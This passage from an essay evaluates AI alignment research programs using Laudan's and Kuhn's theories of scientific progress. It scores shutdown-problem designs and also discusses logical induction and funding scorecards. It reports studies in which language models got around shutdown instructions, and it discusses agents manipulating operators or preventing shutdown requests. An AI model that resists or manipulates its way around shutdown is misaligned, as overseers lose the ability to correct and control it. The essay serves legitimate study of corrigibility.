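In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) deliberately give up the third requirement. Their agent's final goal is to be switched off, and it does useful work as a means to that end. If it escapes human control, it should shut itself down instead of harming anyone. They accept that such an agent may have a reason to manipulate people into switching it off, but argue that this is not so serious.

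*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to convert any goal into one under which an agent accepts correction. Cullen and colleagues describe what seems to be an earlier version, in which the agent acts as if it could refuse a shutdown request without penalty but accepts the request when it comes. An agent that thinks it can refuse this way has no reason to try to prevent the request. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, the method meets the first, second, third and fifth requirements, and an extension deals with the fourth.

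*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that agents maximizing a single reward can't meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments the agent can, among other things, permanently replace its reward with a constant more than twice as large as anything it could otherwise earn in one step. The proof helps explain why a decade of work on better goals was so frustrating, though anyone judging the result should ask how often real agents will have such an option.

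*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as an instruction that a person sends along with their preferences about the task. The agent can block shutdown or cause it by changing the instruction. One condition for preventing this is that preferences about the task must not depend on preferences about shutdown, or the other way round. (Utilities are non-Archimedean if some things matter so much that no amount of anything else can outweigh them.)

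Three of these designs make the agent behave well by having it act on an assumption that may be false. With utility indifference, the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Thornley's agent acts as if it can't affect when it gets switched off, and the transformed agent acts as if it can refuse. Each design could go wrong when its assumption is false in a way that matters. Laudan would probably call acting on such assumptions an external conceptual problem, since it clashes with the view that agents should act on their evidence.

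### Drawing up the balance

The table scores these three proposals on five requirements, each weighted from 1 to 3. A proposal earns a requirement's weight in points for solving it, which means that somebody has argued from the definitions that the agent meets it and nobody has published a counterexample. If a proposal misses a requirement that a rival meets, it has an anomaly and loses that many points. The requirement that the agent not cause its own shutdown gets the lowest weight because two of the sources allow the agent to do so. Goldstein and Robinson build their agent around causing shutdown, and Thorstad drops the requirement, arguing that an agent about to cause a catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown.

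| Problem | Weight | Utility indifference | Incomplete preferences | Corrigibility transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shuts down when told | 3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| 2. Doesn't prevent shutdown | 3 | −3 | +3 | +3 |
| 3. Doesn't cause shutdown | 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4. Builds only agents that obey | 2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| 5. Otherwise pursues its goal | 3 | +3 | −3 | +3 |
| Acts on something that may be false | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
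| Clashes with standard theories of rational choice | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Balance** | | **−1** | **0** | **11** |

Incomplete preferences score one point higher than utility indifference. Suppose a colleague gives the fifth requirement a weight of 4, because a machine that does nothing would meet the other four. The balances become 0 for utility indifference, −1 for incomplete preferences and 12 for the transformation, so utility indifference is now ahead of incomplete preferences.

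The transformation stays first under any choice of weights because it does at least as well as the others in every row. But its entries are based on its inventors' description, while other researchers have examined the other two designs and published their faults. Its lead may partly reflect how little criticism it has received.

It may also have a conceptual problem that the table leaves out. If no single reward can meet all five requirements, it is unclear how a method that converts one goal into another could meet them. The two results might be compatible, perhaps because the transformation was not meant for agents that can rewrite their own rewards. Someone should check whether they are, and either answer would count as progress under Laudan's measure.

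Changing an entry can affect the balance more than changing the weights. Incomplete preferences lose 3 points on the fifth requirement because of Thorstad's coins. Thornley argues that his agents would still be useful, since they would behave like people certain that they couldn't affect when they would die. If he is right, the entry changes from −3 to +3 and the balance rises from 0 to 6. An experiment could settle this disagreement, unlike one about weights.

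### How to count, and who sets the weights

Koertge asked how anyone could count solved problems when every theory seems to solve infinitely many. She granted that the difficulty disappears on Laudan's definition of a problem, because people can feel puzzled about only a few things at a time. Laudan answered differently. He counts only the states of affairs that follow from the theory and that people have already observed, which are always finite in number. His answer helps less with theorems, which cover infinitely many cases that nobody observes. A published list of requirements makes the number finite again, but somebody still had to decide where one requirement ends and the next begins.

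That decision can change the result too. Utility indifference meets part of the second requirement, because the agent never gives anything up to make a press less likely. It fails only when the agent can tie the button to good or bad news. If a judge splits the requirement into these two parts, with a weight of 1.5 each, utility indifference rises from −1 to 2. Incomplete preferences stay at 0, even on the generous assumption that Thornley's theorem covers the coin. The ranking reverses, though nobody has learned anything new about either design. Leaving out the third requirement, as Thorstad does, also puts utility indifference ahead, by 0 to −1.

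Laudan conceded much of this. He called his approach a sketch and wrote that it still needed clear criteria for separating and weighing problems. This is a serious gap for anyone who has to make a decision, and it leaves the table open to the same kind of dispute as the funder's totals of 14 and 13.

Unlike those totals, the table at least lets a judge work out exactly what the order depends on. If the weights are whole numbers and the other entries stay the same, incomplete preferences rank above utility indifference whenever the second and third requirements together weigh more than the fifth. Two judges who disagree about the order can then argue about whether it matters more that an agent leaves its off switch alone or that it does its job well, though they may still not agree.

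The last conceptual problem in the table raises a different objection. *Some Problems for “Progress and Its Problems”* criticizes Laudan for letting a clash with a non-scientific theory count against a scientific one if people regard the non-scientific theory as rational. Koertge was especially surprised that a well-established ideology could count in this way. Laudan replied that such doctrines matter only to the extent that experience supports them. By that standard, a clash with a philosopher's theory of rational choice should probably count little or not at all against Thornley's proposal, since he is designing a machine and not describing an ideal reasoner. Without that row his proposal would lead by 2 points, and raising the fifth weight to 4 would produce a tie.

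The anomaly rule also has the odd effect that the best score can fall as researchers learn more. In 2015 utility indifference had no serious rival, so its failures did not yet count as anomalies and its balance was 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Thornley's incomplete preferences design later solved two of the problems that utility indifference had missed but did worse on the fifth requirement. If we leave out the transformation, the balances are now 1 for utility indifference and 2 for incomplete preferences, so the best score has fallen from 5 to 2.

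To avoid this, a judge should score old and new proposals against the same set of rivals. Against all three, the best balance has risen from −1 in 2015 to 11 now. Without the transformation, it has risen only from 1 to 2. So by Laudan's measure, work on the shutdown problem has made great progress if the claims for the transformation hold up, and very little if they don't. A low balance would not be a reason to abandon a proposal, because Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from thinking it worth working on.

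### Problems that a program makes for itself

Koertge imagined two inmates of a madhouse who have read Laudan. One asks why he is Napoleon, and the other explains that Napoleon was the greatest person who ever lived and so is the first inmate. This raises a new problem, why he has no white horse. They solve that too and congratulate each other on their progress.

Laudan replied that he had never let people choose whatever standards they like, because they have to judge a theory by the best methods available at the time. This deals with the inmates, whose standard is whether an answer pleases them, but not with a competent group that proves correct theorems about difficulties it created. For example, "managing the news" became a problem for shutdown research only because of utility indifference. A sensible rule is that removing such a problem restores the points the program lost when the problem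 appeared and earns nothing more. The group then can't end with a higher balance by inventing puzzles and solving them.

Thorstad argues that the theorems show less than people think, though he doesn't go as far as a harsher critic, who might say that the whole shutdown problem is invented. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, yet drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that would rather keep running might stop if asked, because the request is evidence that something is wrong, or because it cares what people want. The first reason is the idea behind the off-switch game, a model from work on assistance games.

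Several teams have reported that widely used language models resist shutdown in artificial tests, which is some evidence that the problem is real. In the study that Thorstad examines most closely, models solving mathematics problems received a message that asking for the next problem would switch them off. The three most capable of the thirteen models got around the shutdown in about nine runs out of ten. Telling them to allow the shutdown nearly eliminated this behavior in two of the three. In a separate study, explaining exactly how to comply eliminated it in all three models tested.

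These reports describe an empirical problem in Laudan's sense, but they don't obviously favor the formal program. Clear instructions were enough to stop the resistance in some of the tests, while Thornley's training has so far only roughly halved it in small models. The tests differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, if clear instructions work generally, resistance of this kind will be an anomaly for the formal proposals until one of them works equally well.

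However, these experiments mostly concern the first requirement. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a recent test of whether agents obey shutdown requests, doesn't measure whether they try to stop people from making one. An agent that talked its operator out of ever asking would get a perfect score. The test also covers only goals given in the agent's instructions, not bad goals it may have picked up in training, which are the case Thornley had in mind. *ShutdownMod* recommends tests in which agents can influence whether the request arrives. If agents with bad goals didn't try to influence the request in such a test, it would be harder to justify giving the second requirement a weight of 3. At a weight of 2, utility indifference would move ahead of incomplete preferences.

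## Kuhn's five values and fruitfulness, tried on logical induction

Two judges who use Laudan's measure can agree about every entry in the table and still disagree about the weights. Kuhn thought that scientists disagree in this way all the time and that science would suffer if they stopped. He explained why in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, an essay in *The Essential Tension* (1977), where he replied to critics who had accused him of reducing the choice between theories to "mob psychology".

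### Five values and two ways to disagree

Kuhn listed five standard characteristics of a good theory and didn't claim that the list was complete. The last column gives a possible meaning of each for a formal program.

| Value | What Kuhn meant | What it can mean for a formal program |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The theory's consequences agree with experiments and observations | The definitions fit clear cases of the original idea, or real systems behave as the theorems imply |
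| Consistency | The theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories | The definitions contain no contradiction and fit established mathematics |
| Scope | Its consequences go well beyond what its inventors designed it to explain | The theorems cover more than the examples that motivated the definitions |
| Simplicity | It brings order to facts that would otherwise look unconnected | A few assumptions are enough, or the method needs little computation |
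| Fruitfulness | It leads to new phenomena, or to unnoticed relationships among known ones | The definitions lead to new results, better definitions or usable designs |

Scientists who share all five values may still understand one of them, such as simplicity, differently. Predicting where Mars would be next Tuesday took about as much arithmetic with Copernicus's astronomy as with Ptolemy's. But to explain roughly why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. Kuhn points out that computing positions was the astronomers' job, so the sense of simplicity that favored Copernicus wasn't the one most natural to them, though it mattered to Kepler and Galileo.

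The values can also conflict. Consistency favored Ptolemy's system over Copernicus's, because the physics of the time assumed a stationary earth to explain falling stones and water pumps. Accuracy favored neither system until Kepler revised Copernicus's, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Accuracy alone can also favor different theories on different facts. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions. The rival theory, that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. A chemist who cared only about accuracy still had to decide which of these facts mattered more.

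McMullin (1983), in *Values in Science*, separates judging how far a theory has some quality from judging how much that quality matters. Bohr and Einstein agreed on the predictive accuracy of quantum theory, but Einstein thought it lacked coherence, simplicity and consistency with the rest of physics, and he tended to put simplicity first. Bohr admitted the inconsistency with older physics but gave more weight to the successful predictions.

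Kuhn concluded that the five values influence a choice without determining it. He saw this as an advantage, because if all scientists followed one rule, they would all change theories at the same moment, and nobody would work on a new theory while it still looked worse than the old one. Disagreement helps a field by spreading the risk, but it is less helpful to a funder deciding on a single grant.

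*Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to the word "values" because people may choose their values as they please and agree to differ, so the word suggests that the criteria are matters of free choice too. McMullin answers that scientists shaped the list over centuries as they learned what to expect of a good theory. That defense is reasonable for physics, but alignment theory has no such history, since nobody has yet followed a formal program through to a safe system much more capable than people. Kuhn also trusted the collective judgment of a trained community, but often the only people who know a formal program well enough to judge it are the ones working on it.

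### Three meanings of fruitfulness

Fruitfulness is probably the most important of Kuhn's five values for a formal program, because accuracy is so hard to check. Philosophers have also interpreted fruitfulness in more ways than any of the others.

Kuhn called a theory fruitful if it leads to new findings. Carnap used the word more specifically in his 1950 book, which contained his first rule for the urn and also discussed how to replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one. He said the new concept should be similar enough to the old one, exact, fruitful and, if those three allow it, simple. He considered a concept fruitful if it supports many general statements, which are laws if the concept is about the world and theorems if it belongs to logic.

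Carnap's example was fish. People once used the word for almost anything that swims, including whales. Zoologists narrowed it to cold-blooded animals with gills because they could make far more generalizations about that group. Carnap therefore thought that fruitfulness could justify moving away from a word's ordinary meaning. This is good advice in zoology but risky for a word like "safe", because researchers might narrow the definition until it supports beautiful theorems but no longer covers the behavior that worried people. Carnap's requirement that the new meaning be similar to the old one is supposed to prevent this, but he did not make it strict.

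Fertility in McMullin's sense takes longer to observe. A fertile theory has survived because researchers have repeatedly found ways to modify it that overcome anomalies and extend it to new areas. Debate between AI systems has such a record. The obfuscated arguments problem could have ended the program, but the repairs led to new results.

A program can be fruitful in one sense and not in another. A definition that supports fifty theorems in the paper that introduces it would satisfy Carnap, but it has no record of fruitfulness in McMullin's sense until somebody has had to change it.

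### Is fruitfulness good in itself?

Nolan (1999), in *Is Fertility Virtuous In Its Own Right?*, argues that fruitfulness is not a virtue in its own right. He thinks that disclosing new phenomena, as Kuhn put it, is mostly a matter of scope. If fruitfulness instead means raising new problems, it's an odd thing to praise, because it suggests that the theory needs improvement. Researchers may well prefer such a theory because it gives them something to do, but that doesn't make it a better theory.

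People who call a theory fruitful usually mean that it has a prospect of improvement. Nolan compares this prospect to a lottery ticket, which is worth having only because of the prize. Here the prize is a later version of the theory that is, say, more accurate or wider in scope.

The value of a record of past improvement needs a different explanation, because those improvements have already happened. Nolan imagines a theory in its third version and a brand-new rival that is equally good in every other way. He argues for preferring the older theory because somebody stated its general idea before the second and third versions succeeded, so their successes were new evidence for that idea. The rival's general idea came after all the evidence was in. A record of fruitfulness is therefore worth something only if predicting new facts counts for more than explaining known ones, as Lakatos believed.

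McMullin thought that a theory's long fertility was a good reason to believe it describes something real. In *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*, Schindler examined McMullin's preferred example, the Bohr-Sommerfeld model of the atom, and found that it doesn't support the argument.

Nolan's account is useful to a funder in two ways. A grant pays for future work, so a funder should care about a program's promise even if promise is no evidence of truth. The account also helps avoid double counting. If a judge gives a program credit for scope because its definition has many consequences, the judge shouldn't credit those consequences again under fruitfulness.

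Alignment researchers have also asked whether a paradigm will lead to good new ones. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* recounts, from uncertain memory, a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth thought natural abstraction, roughly the idea that different minds will settle on the same high-level concepts, was not yet a good paradigm for alignment but was likely to produce a better one. He guessed the right paradigm was about three paradigms away. He also doubted that AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of systems that may not be aligned, would lead to new paradigms, even if it made progress on its own problems.

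Success here would bring only a chance at further success. If each of three steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is one in eight, and at 80% it is about a half. Nobody can estimate such chances well. One commenter on the post added that groups agree much more easily that somebody solved a problem than that somebody improved their understanding. An individual may reasonably pursue understanding, but outsiders will mostly judge the work by problems solved.

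### How logical induction works

Logical induction is a good test of these distinctions because its supporters and critics mostly agree about the facts. It addresses a problem with how standard probability theory treats mathematical statements. Someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of π might sensibly give a 10% chance that it is a 7, but the theory doesn't allow this. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, and a statement can't be less probable than one that implies it, so the person must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. In general, the theory requires an ideal reasoner to be certain of every theorem, including those that nobody has proved.

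Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, described a reasoner who writes down probabilities every day and improves them. Their definition has three parts:

- A deductive process publishes a growing list of proved statements, much as mathematicians might add checked proofs to a database.
- A market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement on every day. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 30%.
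- Traders buy and sell at these prices. Each trader is a strategy that a computer can work out efficiently, which means that on day *n* the computing time is at most some polynomial in *n*.

A trader's shares on day *n* have a possible value for each assignment of truth and falsehood that fits what the deductive process has published so far. If the trader bought *s* shares of a statement at price *p*, those shares add *s*(1 − *p*) to the value if the statement is true and −*sp* if it is false. A trader exploits the market if the possible values over all days have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

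Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The proof appears on day 10. Before then the trader has spent at most $4.50, which is the most they can lose. On day 10 they hold ten shares that cost $5 and are worth $10. By day 100 they are $50 ahead, and their profit never stops growing, so this market isn't a logical inductor. If the price had gone to $1 on day 10 and stayed there, the profit would have stopped at $4.50. The criterion allows mistakes like the early 50-cent price, as long as no efficient trader can keep profiting from them.

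Traders can also profit without knowing whether any particular statement is true. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two statements that no one can prove individually, although there is a proof that at least one is true. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents. The shares cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 once the proof appears.

Statements that refer to their own prices seem to rule out a market that no efficient trader can exploit. Take "the price of this statement on day *n* is below 80 cents". The statement is true and worth buying if its price is below 80 cents, and false and worth selling otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which they sell, there must be a price at which they do neither. The prices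 of statements like this one approach 80 cents.

The logical induction algorithm gives each efficient trader a budget and combines these traders into one large trader, adding more of them every day. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day *n*, whatever turns out to be true. The large trader's total gain stays below $1, so it can't exploit the market, and therefore neither can any trader inside it.

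### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues proved most of the consequences by describing a trader who would get rich if the market lacked the property in question.

For example, the price of every statement converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it when it was high, earning at least 20 cents each time with little risk. In the limit, the prices obey the ordinary laws of probability.

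The market also learns patterns long before proofs are available. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. Running the program on any one input proves the statement for that input. Once *n* is large enough, a logical inductor gives the *n*th such statement a probability near 1 by day *n*, even if the program would take a million years to finish. If there's no efficient way to predict far-off digits of π, it learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular one is a 7.

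Calibration is a little weaker than it sounds. Among statements given a probability of about 80%, the share that are true approaches 80% if it converges, but it may not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements in batches of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where one unpredictable digit decides whether a whole batch is true. A reasonable person would give each statement 50%, but after a large batch almost all of their estimates would look far too high or almost all far too low.

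A logical inductor also trusts its later beliefs. Its current probability for a statement, given that it will later assign that statement a probability above 95%, is at least about 95%. (Garrabrant and colleagues state this more carefully, to allow for statements about the inductor's own prices.) This result bears directly on MIRI's problem of how an agent can trust a smarter successor. Gödel's theorem had been an obstacle for agents that relied on formal proof, but a logical inductor gets a weaker kind of trust from experience.

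All of these guarantees hold only eventually, and there is no general way to compute how long that takes. One can change the prices on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor, so a logical inductor could price "1 + 1 = 2" at zero for the first billion days.

### The first four values

Logical induction does best on scope. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that people had wanted from good reasoning about unproved statements. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, that a computer can run it and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and ten others followed. They knew about those ten in advance and had tried to achieve some of them before, so these weren't surprises in Lakatos's sense. But a skeptic can check that other people had stated many of the properties in papers from the 1950s and 1960s.

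The results on the remaining five are mixed. One is that a reasoner who sees more and more examples of a general rule should approach certainty that the rule is true. No computable method can do this and also have consistent beliefs in the limit, so counting this as a failure would be unfair. The algorithm isn't efficient, and it can't choose which questions to think about. Garrabrant and colleagues had no firm result on the last two, which concern impossible suppositions and the use of old evidence.

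The logical induction criterion does well on consistency because it fits established theory. Since the 1930s philosophers have defended the laws of probability by showing that a bookmaker can take money from anyone who breaks them. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened this argument by considering only bookmakers with limited computing time. The result is awkward, though, because it is a theory of limited reasoners, but their algorithm for such a reasoner needs far more computing power than any of the bookmakers it resists.

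Whether logical induction is simple depends on the sense of simplicity a judge has in mind, as it did for Copernicus's astronomy. The criterion takes one sentence to state, but the computation is hopelessly slow, and Garrabrant and colleagues themselves called the runtime "abysmal". As they describe it, the algorithm tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every combination of true and false for the statements being priced. For only 30 statements there are about a billion combinations, and if prices were in whole cents there would be more than 10⁶⁰ lists to try.

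Accuracy is the hardest value to judge. If it means fitting clear cases of good reasoning, the twelve properties are strong evidence of it. If it means describing real systems, no experiment can show that a system isn't a logical inductor, because any behavior over a finite time is compatible with the criterion.

Researchers can still test the narrower idea that good forecasters are hard to exploit. In 2024 Daniel Paleka and colleagues scored language models by how much a trader could earn from contradictions in their forecasts, such as giving two rival parties each a 60% chance of winning the same election. Models with fewer contradictions tended to forecast more accurately. This is encouraging, but most of the credit should go to the argument about bookmakers, which is much older than logical induction.

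### What people built on it

Logical induction is very fruitful by Carnap's standard, since one definition supports twelve groups of theorems. Part of this was by design. Garrabrant and colleagues let traders use polynomial-time computations because these combine conveniently, and they say a market of faster, simpler traders would lack some of the properties. A mathematician would call this a sensible choice of definition, but a skeptic could reply that it shows what makes theorems easy to prove without showing what makes reasoning good.

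A record in McMullin's sense requires later work, and some has built on logical induction. In 2017 Vanessa Kosoy adapted logical induction's market idea to forecasting with incomplete models, which describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. Incomplete models later became central to Kosoy's program, infra-Bayesianism.

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer departed further from the original in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent has to make decisions, not just set prices. It uses rules instead of traders, and each rule recommends an action and predicts its reward. The agent tries every efficient rule infinitely often and follows those whose recommended actions earn the predicted reward. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such an agent learns to value a bet on hard-to-predict digits at its average payoff, and worked out which strategies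 several such agents can settle on when they play a game repeatedly.

This is the best support for the claim that logical induction led to a good new paradigm, or at least a new framework. The new framework kept the idea of a reasoner that no efficient rule can consistently beat, but dropped logical induction's prices for statements of logic. Whether that counts as modifying the theory or replacing it depends on where a judge draws the program's boundary. Nolan thinks either description is fine as long as the judge sticks to it.

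The 2016 paper also lists several hopes for logical induction, so we can check which ones didn't come true. Garrabrant and colleagues compared their algorithm to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which no computer can run. Many practical methods in statistics and machine learning use the same basic idea as that predictor, combining experts and rewarding the accurate ones. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped logical induction would lead to practical methods in a similar way. They also expected economists and game theorists to use logical inductors in place of ideal reasoners, and hoped AI designers would get new guarantees of reliability.

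Ten years later, the work on decisions and games has partly fulfilled the second hope, although that work uses its own definition. Nobody seems to have derived a widely used practical method or a guarantee for a real AI system. In 2022 Alex Flint published an explanation for software engineers with a Python version of the algorithm, which helps readers understand the algorithm but doesn't make it fast enough to use. Meanwhile, developers have trained language models to make good guesses about mathematics without using any of these definitions.

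One of MIRI's own problems also stayed open. Its agent that takes $5 instead of $10 goes wrong because it reasons badly about an action it won't take. Garrabrant and colleagues had hoped that a logical inductor would handle such suppositions sensibly. Before 1994, for example, mathematicians could say something interesting about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, but now that the theorem is proved, anything follows from that supposition. A logical inductor probably has reasonable beliefs about such a question before there is a proof, but Garrabrant and colleagues had no theorem that guaranteed it.

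MIRI's own rating for logical uncertainty fell after 2016, which could mean that the idea soon stopped producing results, but MIRI had predicted the drop, and the year after a major result is often quiet. A short record of modifications is also ambiguous because, as Nolan points out, a theory that never needed changing would have no such record. Debate has a longer record partly because it failed in an obvious way in 2020. No experiment can contradict the logical induction criterion, so nobody has been forced to repair it.

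### Two fair judges

Suppose two people have read the same papers and accept everything above. One advises a mathematics institute and the other an AI safety fund. They might fill in the five values like this.

| Value | The institute's adviser | The fund's adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High: it has most of the properties people wanted | Unknown: no finite test can count against it |
| Consistency | High: it extends the standard argument for probability | Medium: the limited reasoner needs enormous computing power |
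| Scope | High: it covers every statement in a formal language | Medium: it doesn't cover what to think about or how to act |
| Simplicity | High: one short criterion | Low: nobody can run the algorithm at a useful size |
| Fruitfulness | High: many theorems and at least two new lines of theory | Low so far: no practical method and no safer design |

The institute's adviser concludes that logical induction is one of the best results in the field. The fund's adviser concludes that it is a fine piece of mathematics but gives little reason to award the next grant. Neither is mistaken, because the first is judging what Garrabrant and colleagues achieved and the second is judging what more funding would produce.

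Some of the disagreement would disappear if the two advisers agreed in advance what each word means. For instance, they could decide that simplicity refers to the number of assumptions, with running time judged separately, and that fruitfulness means progress towards MIRI's original alignment problem. The theorem about trusting one's later beliefs is relevant to that problem, but nobody has used it in a design. The institute's adviser would therefore have to lower the entry for fruitfulness, and the fund's adviser would have to give the theorem some credit.

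The advisers would still weigh the values differently, as Bohr and Einstein did. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* also discusses Samir Okasha's argument that there may be no acceptable way to combine the rankings of theories by each value into a single ranking. But the advisers can at least say what would change their minds. An approximation that runs in reasonable time and keeps a useful part of the guarantees would improve the fund adviser's opinion of logical induction's simplicity and fruitfulness. The institute's adviser might think less of the criterion if somebody found a market that meets it but reasons in an obviously foolish way forever, rather than only for a long initial period.

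## How informal scorecards work, and what adding up criteria requires

The advisers who disagreed about logical induction were judging one program, so a list of strengths and weaknesses was enough. A funder with forty applications has to rank them. Most people do this with some kind of scorecard, but combining its entries into one ranking requires more assumptions than it seems to.

### Scorecards in use

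Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared eleven proposals, including debate, on four criteria:

- **Outer alignment.** If training worked perfectly, would a system that did as well as possible by the training objective do what people want?
- **Inner alignment.** Will training really produce a system with that objective, and not one that only behaves as if it had it?
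- **Training competitiveness.** Could a team that used the proposal keep up with teams that didn't?
- **Performance competitiveness.** Would the finished system be as capable as its rivals?

Earlier writers had mostly looked at one proposal at a time, or had neglected inner alignment. The list of proposals is now mainly of historical interest, but people still use the criteria.

Hubinger answered the questions in prose and gave no totals, which was sensible because a proposal has to pass all four tests. Suppose one proposal has a 90% chance of passing each test, while another is certain to pass three and has a 10% chance of passing the fourth. Their averages are fairly close, at 90% and 77.5%, but if the chances are independent, the first has a 66% chance of passing all four tests and the second has a 10% chance. The criteria also apply only to proposals for building a system, so they can't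 be used to judge logical induction.

Charitable funders, especially in the effective altruism movement, often use importance, tractability and neglectedness. In the careful version these are three ratios:

- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars.

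Multiplying them gives the good done per extra dollar. Suppose solving problem A completely is worth 100 units and people already spend $20 million a year on it, while B is worth 40 units and gets $2 million. Each 1% increase in spending on a problem solves 0.02% of A or 0.03% of B. An extra $1 million is a 5% increase for A, which solves 0.1% of the problem and is worth 0.1 units. For B it is a 50% increase, which solves 1.5% and is worth 0.6 units, so B is the better choice.

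A reviewer might instead rate importance, tractability and neglectedness from 1 to 5 and add the ratings. This ranks programs in the same order as multiplying the factors only if each extra point always stands for the same multiple, such as three times as important or three times as neglected. For a formal program, tractability is the hardest factor to estimate, because nobody knows what share of the shutdown problem a new theorem solves.

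The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual survey of the field, covers far more work in much less depth. For the 2025 edition, the reviewers sorted about 70 research agendas and spent about two hours on each. According to its *Methodology*, they also tagged the agendas with their best guess about which of thirteen problems each would affect if it succeeded. The problems come from a list that the researcher known as davidad published in 2023.

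Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists the number of agendas tagged with each problem. Goals that fail to carry over to new situations have 29, the danger that a superintelligent system could fool its supervisors has 26, and the difficulty of specifying human values has 24. Corrigibility has 6, and plans too complicated for people to understand have none.

Using these tags as scores would be a mistake. They are assigned on the assumption that an agenda succeeds, so one with a 1% chance of working gets the same tag as one with a 50% chance. A problem with few agendas may be neglected, or researchers may have good reasons to think it hopeless. Two hours is also too short to catch every error. Someone from one of the groups in the review pointed out that the group's entry gave apparently invented titles for three pieces of work and listed a critique that didn't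 seem to exist. The reviewers called the survey shallow, and it is much more useful for finding work than for ranking it.

Funders can also ask experts. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a survey in which 53 specialists rated 105 areas of AI reliability and security research for importance and tractability. A survey like this has to combine ratings across criteria and across people. With about twice as many areas as specialists, some of the averages probably depend on only a few answers.

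### Three programs that rank in a circle

A judge who distrusts numbers might rank the programs on each criterion without scoring them, then compare them two at a time. The table gives one defensible set of rankings for three programs from earlier sections.

| Criterion | Debate | Incomplete preferences | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental evidence | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Scope of the theorems | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
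| Simplicity of the main idea | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Debate beats incomplete preferences on evidence and scope, incomplete preferences beat logical induction on evidence and simplicity, and logical induction beats debate on scope and simplicity. Each program beats one of the others on a majority of the criteria and loses to the other, so none comes first. If a committee compares two programs and then compares the winner with the third, the third will win, whichever two the committee starts with.

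Giving 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third produces a tie at 6 points each. Oddly, this scoring also lets an experiment on one program change how the other two rank against each other. Suppose a new experiment on logical induction lifts it above incomplete preferences to second place on evidence. Incomplete preferences then drop to 5 points and fall behind debate, which still has 6.

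Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argued that no method based only on rankings can avoid all such trouble. He used a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, with criteria in place of voters and theories in place of candidates. Arrow proved that with three or more candidates no method can meet four conditions, which for research programs are:

- **Any rankings.** The method produces an overall order however the criteria rank the programs.
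- **Agreement.** If one program beats another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
- **Independence.** The order of two programs depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- **No dictator.** There is no criterion that decides the overall order of two programs whenever it ranks one above the other.

The case of two criteria shows why these conditions conflict. Suppose program A ranks above B on evidence, B ranks above A on scope, and the method puts A first. By independence, it must put A above B whenever the two criteria rank them this way. Now suppose the order is A, B, C on evidence and B, C, A on scope. The method puts A above B, and it puts B above C because both criteria do. It must therefore put A above C, although C ranks higher on scope. The method has again followed evidence over scope, and repeating the step with other orders shows that it must follow evidence in every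 comparison. Calling A and B a tie leads to a contradiction in much the same way.

Kuhn worried that there are too many reasonable ways to combine the criteria, but there are none if Arrow's conditions are fair requirements for judging theories.

Okasha considered several ways out. One is to compare only two theories at a time, which is enough to choose between Ptolemy and Copernicus but not for a funding round. Another is to accept a dictator, a single criterion that overrides the others. A strict empiricist, for example, could rank theories by how well they fit the data and use simplicity only to break ties. But data contain random errors, and a theory that fits the data perfectly may be fitting the errors too. This rule would also leave many formal alignment programs tied, because they have no experimental evidence, so the judge would have to choose the next criterion. Asking only for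 the best theory instead of a full ranking doesn't help much, because similar impossibility results apply.

Michael Morreau objected in 2015 that the first condition is too strong, because a method doesn't need to handle rankings that could never occur. A voter can rank candidates in any order, but a theory's simplicity is fixed, and Kuhn's criteria can rank a given set of rival theories in only a few ways.

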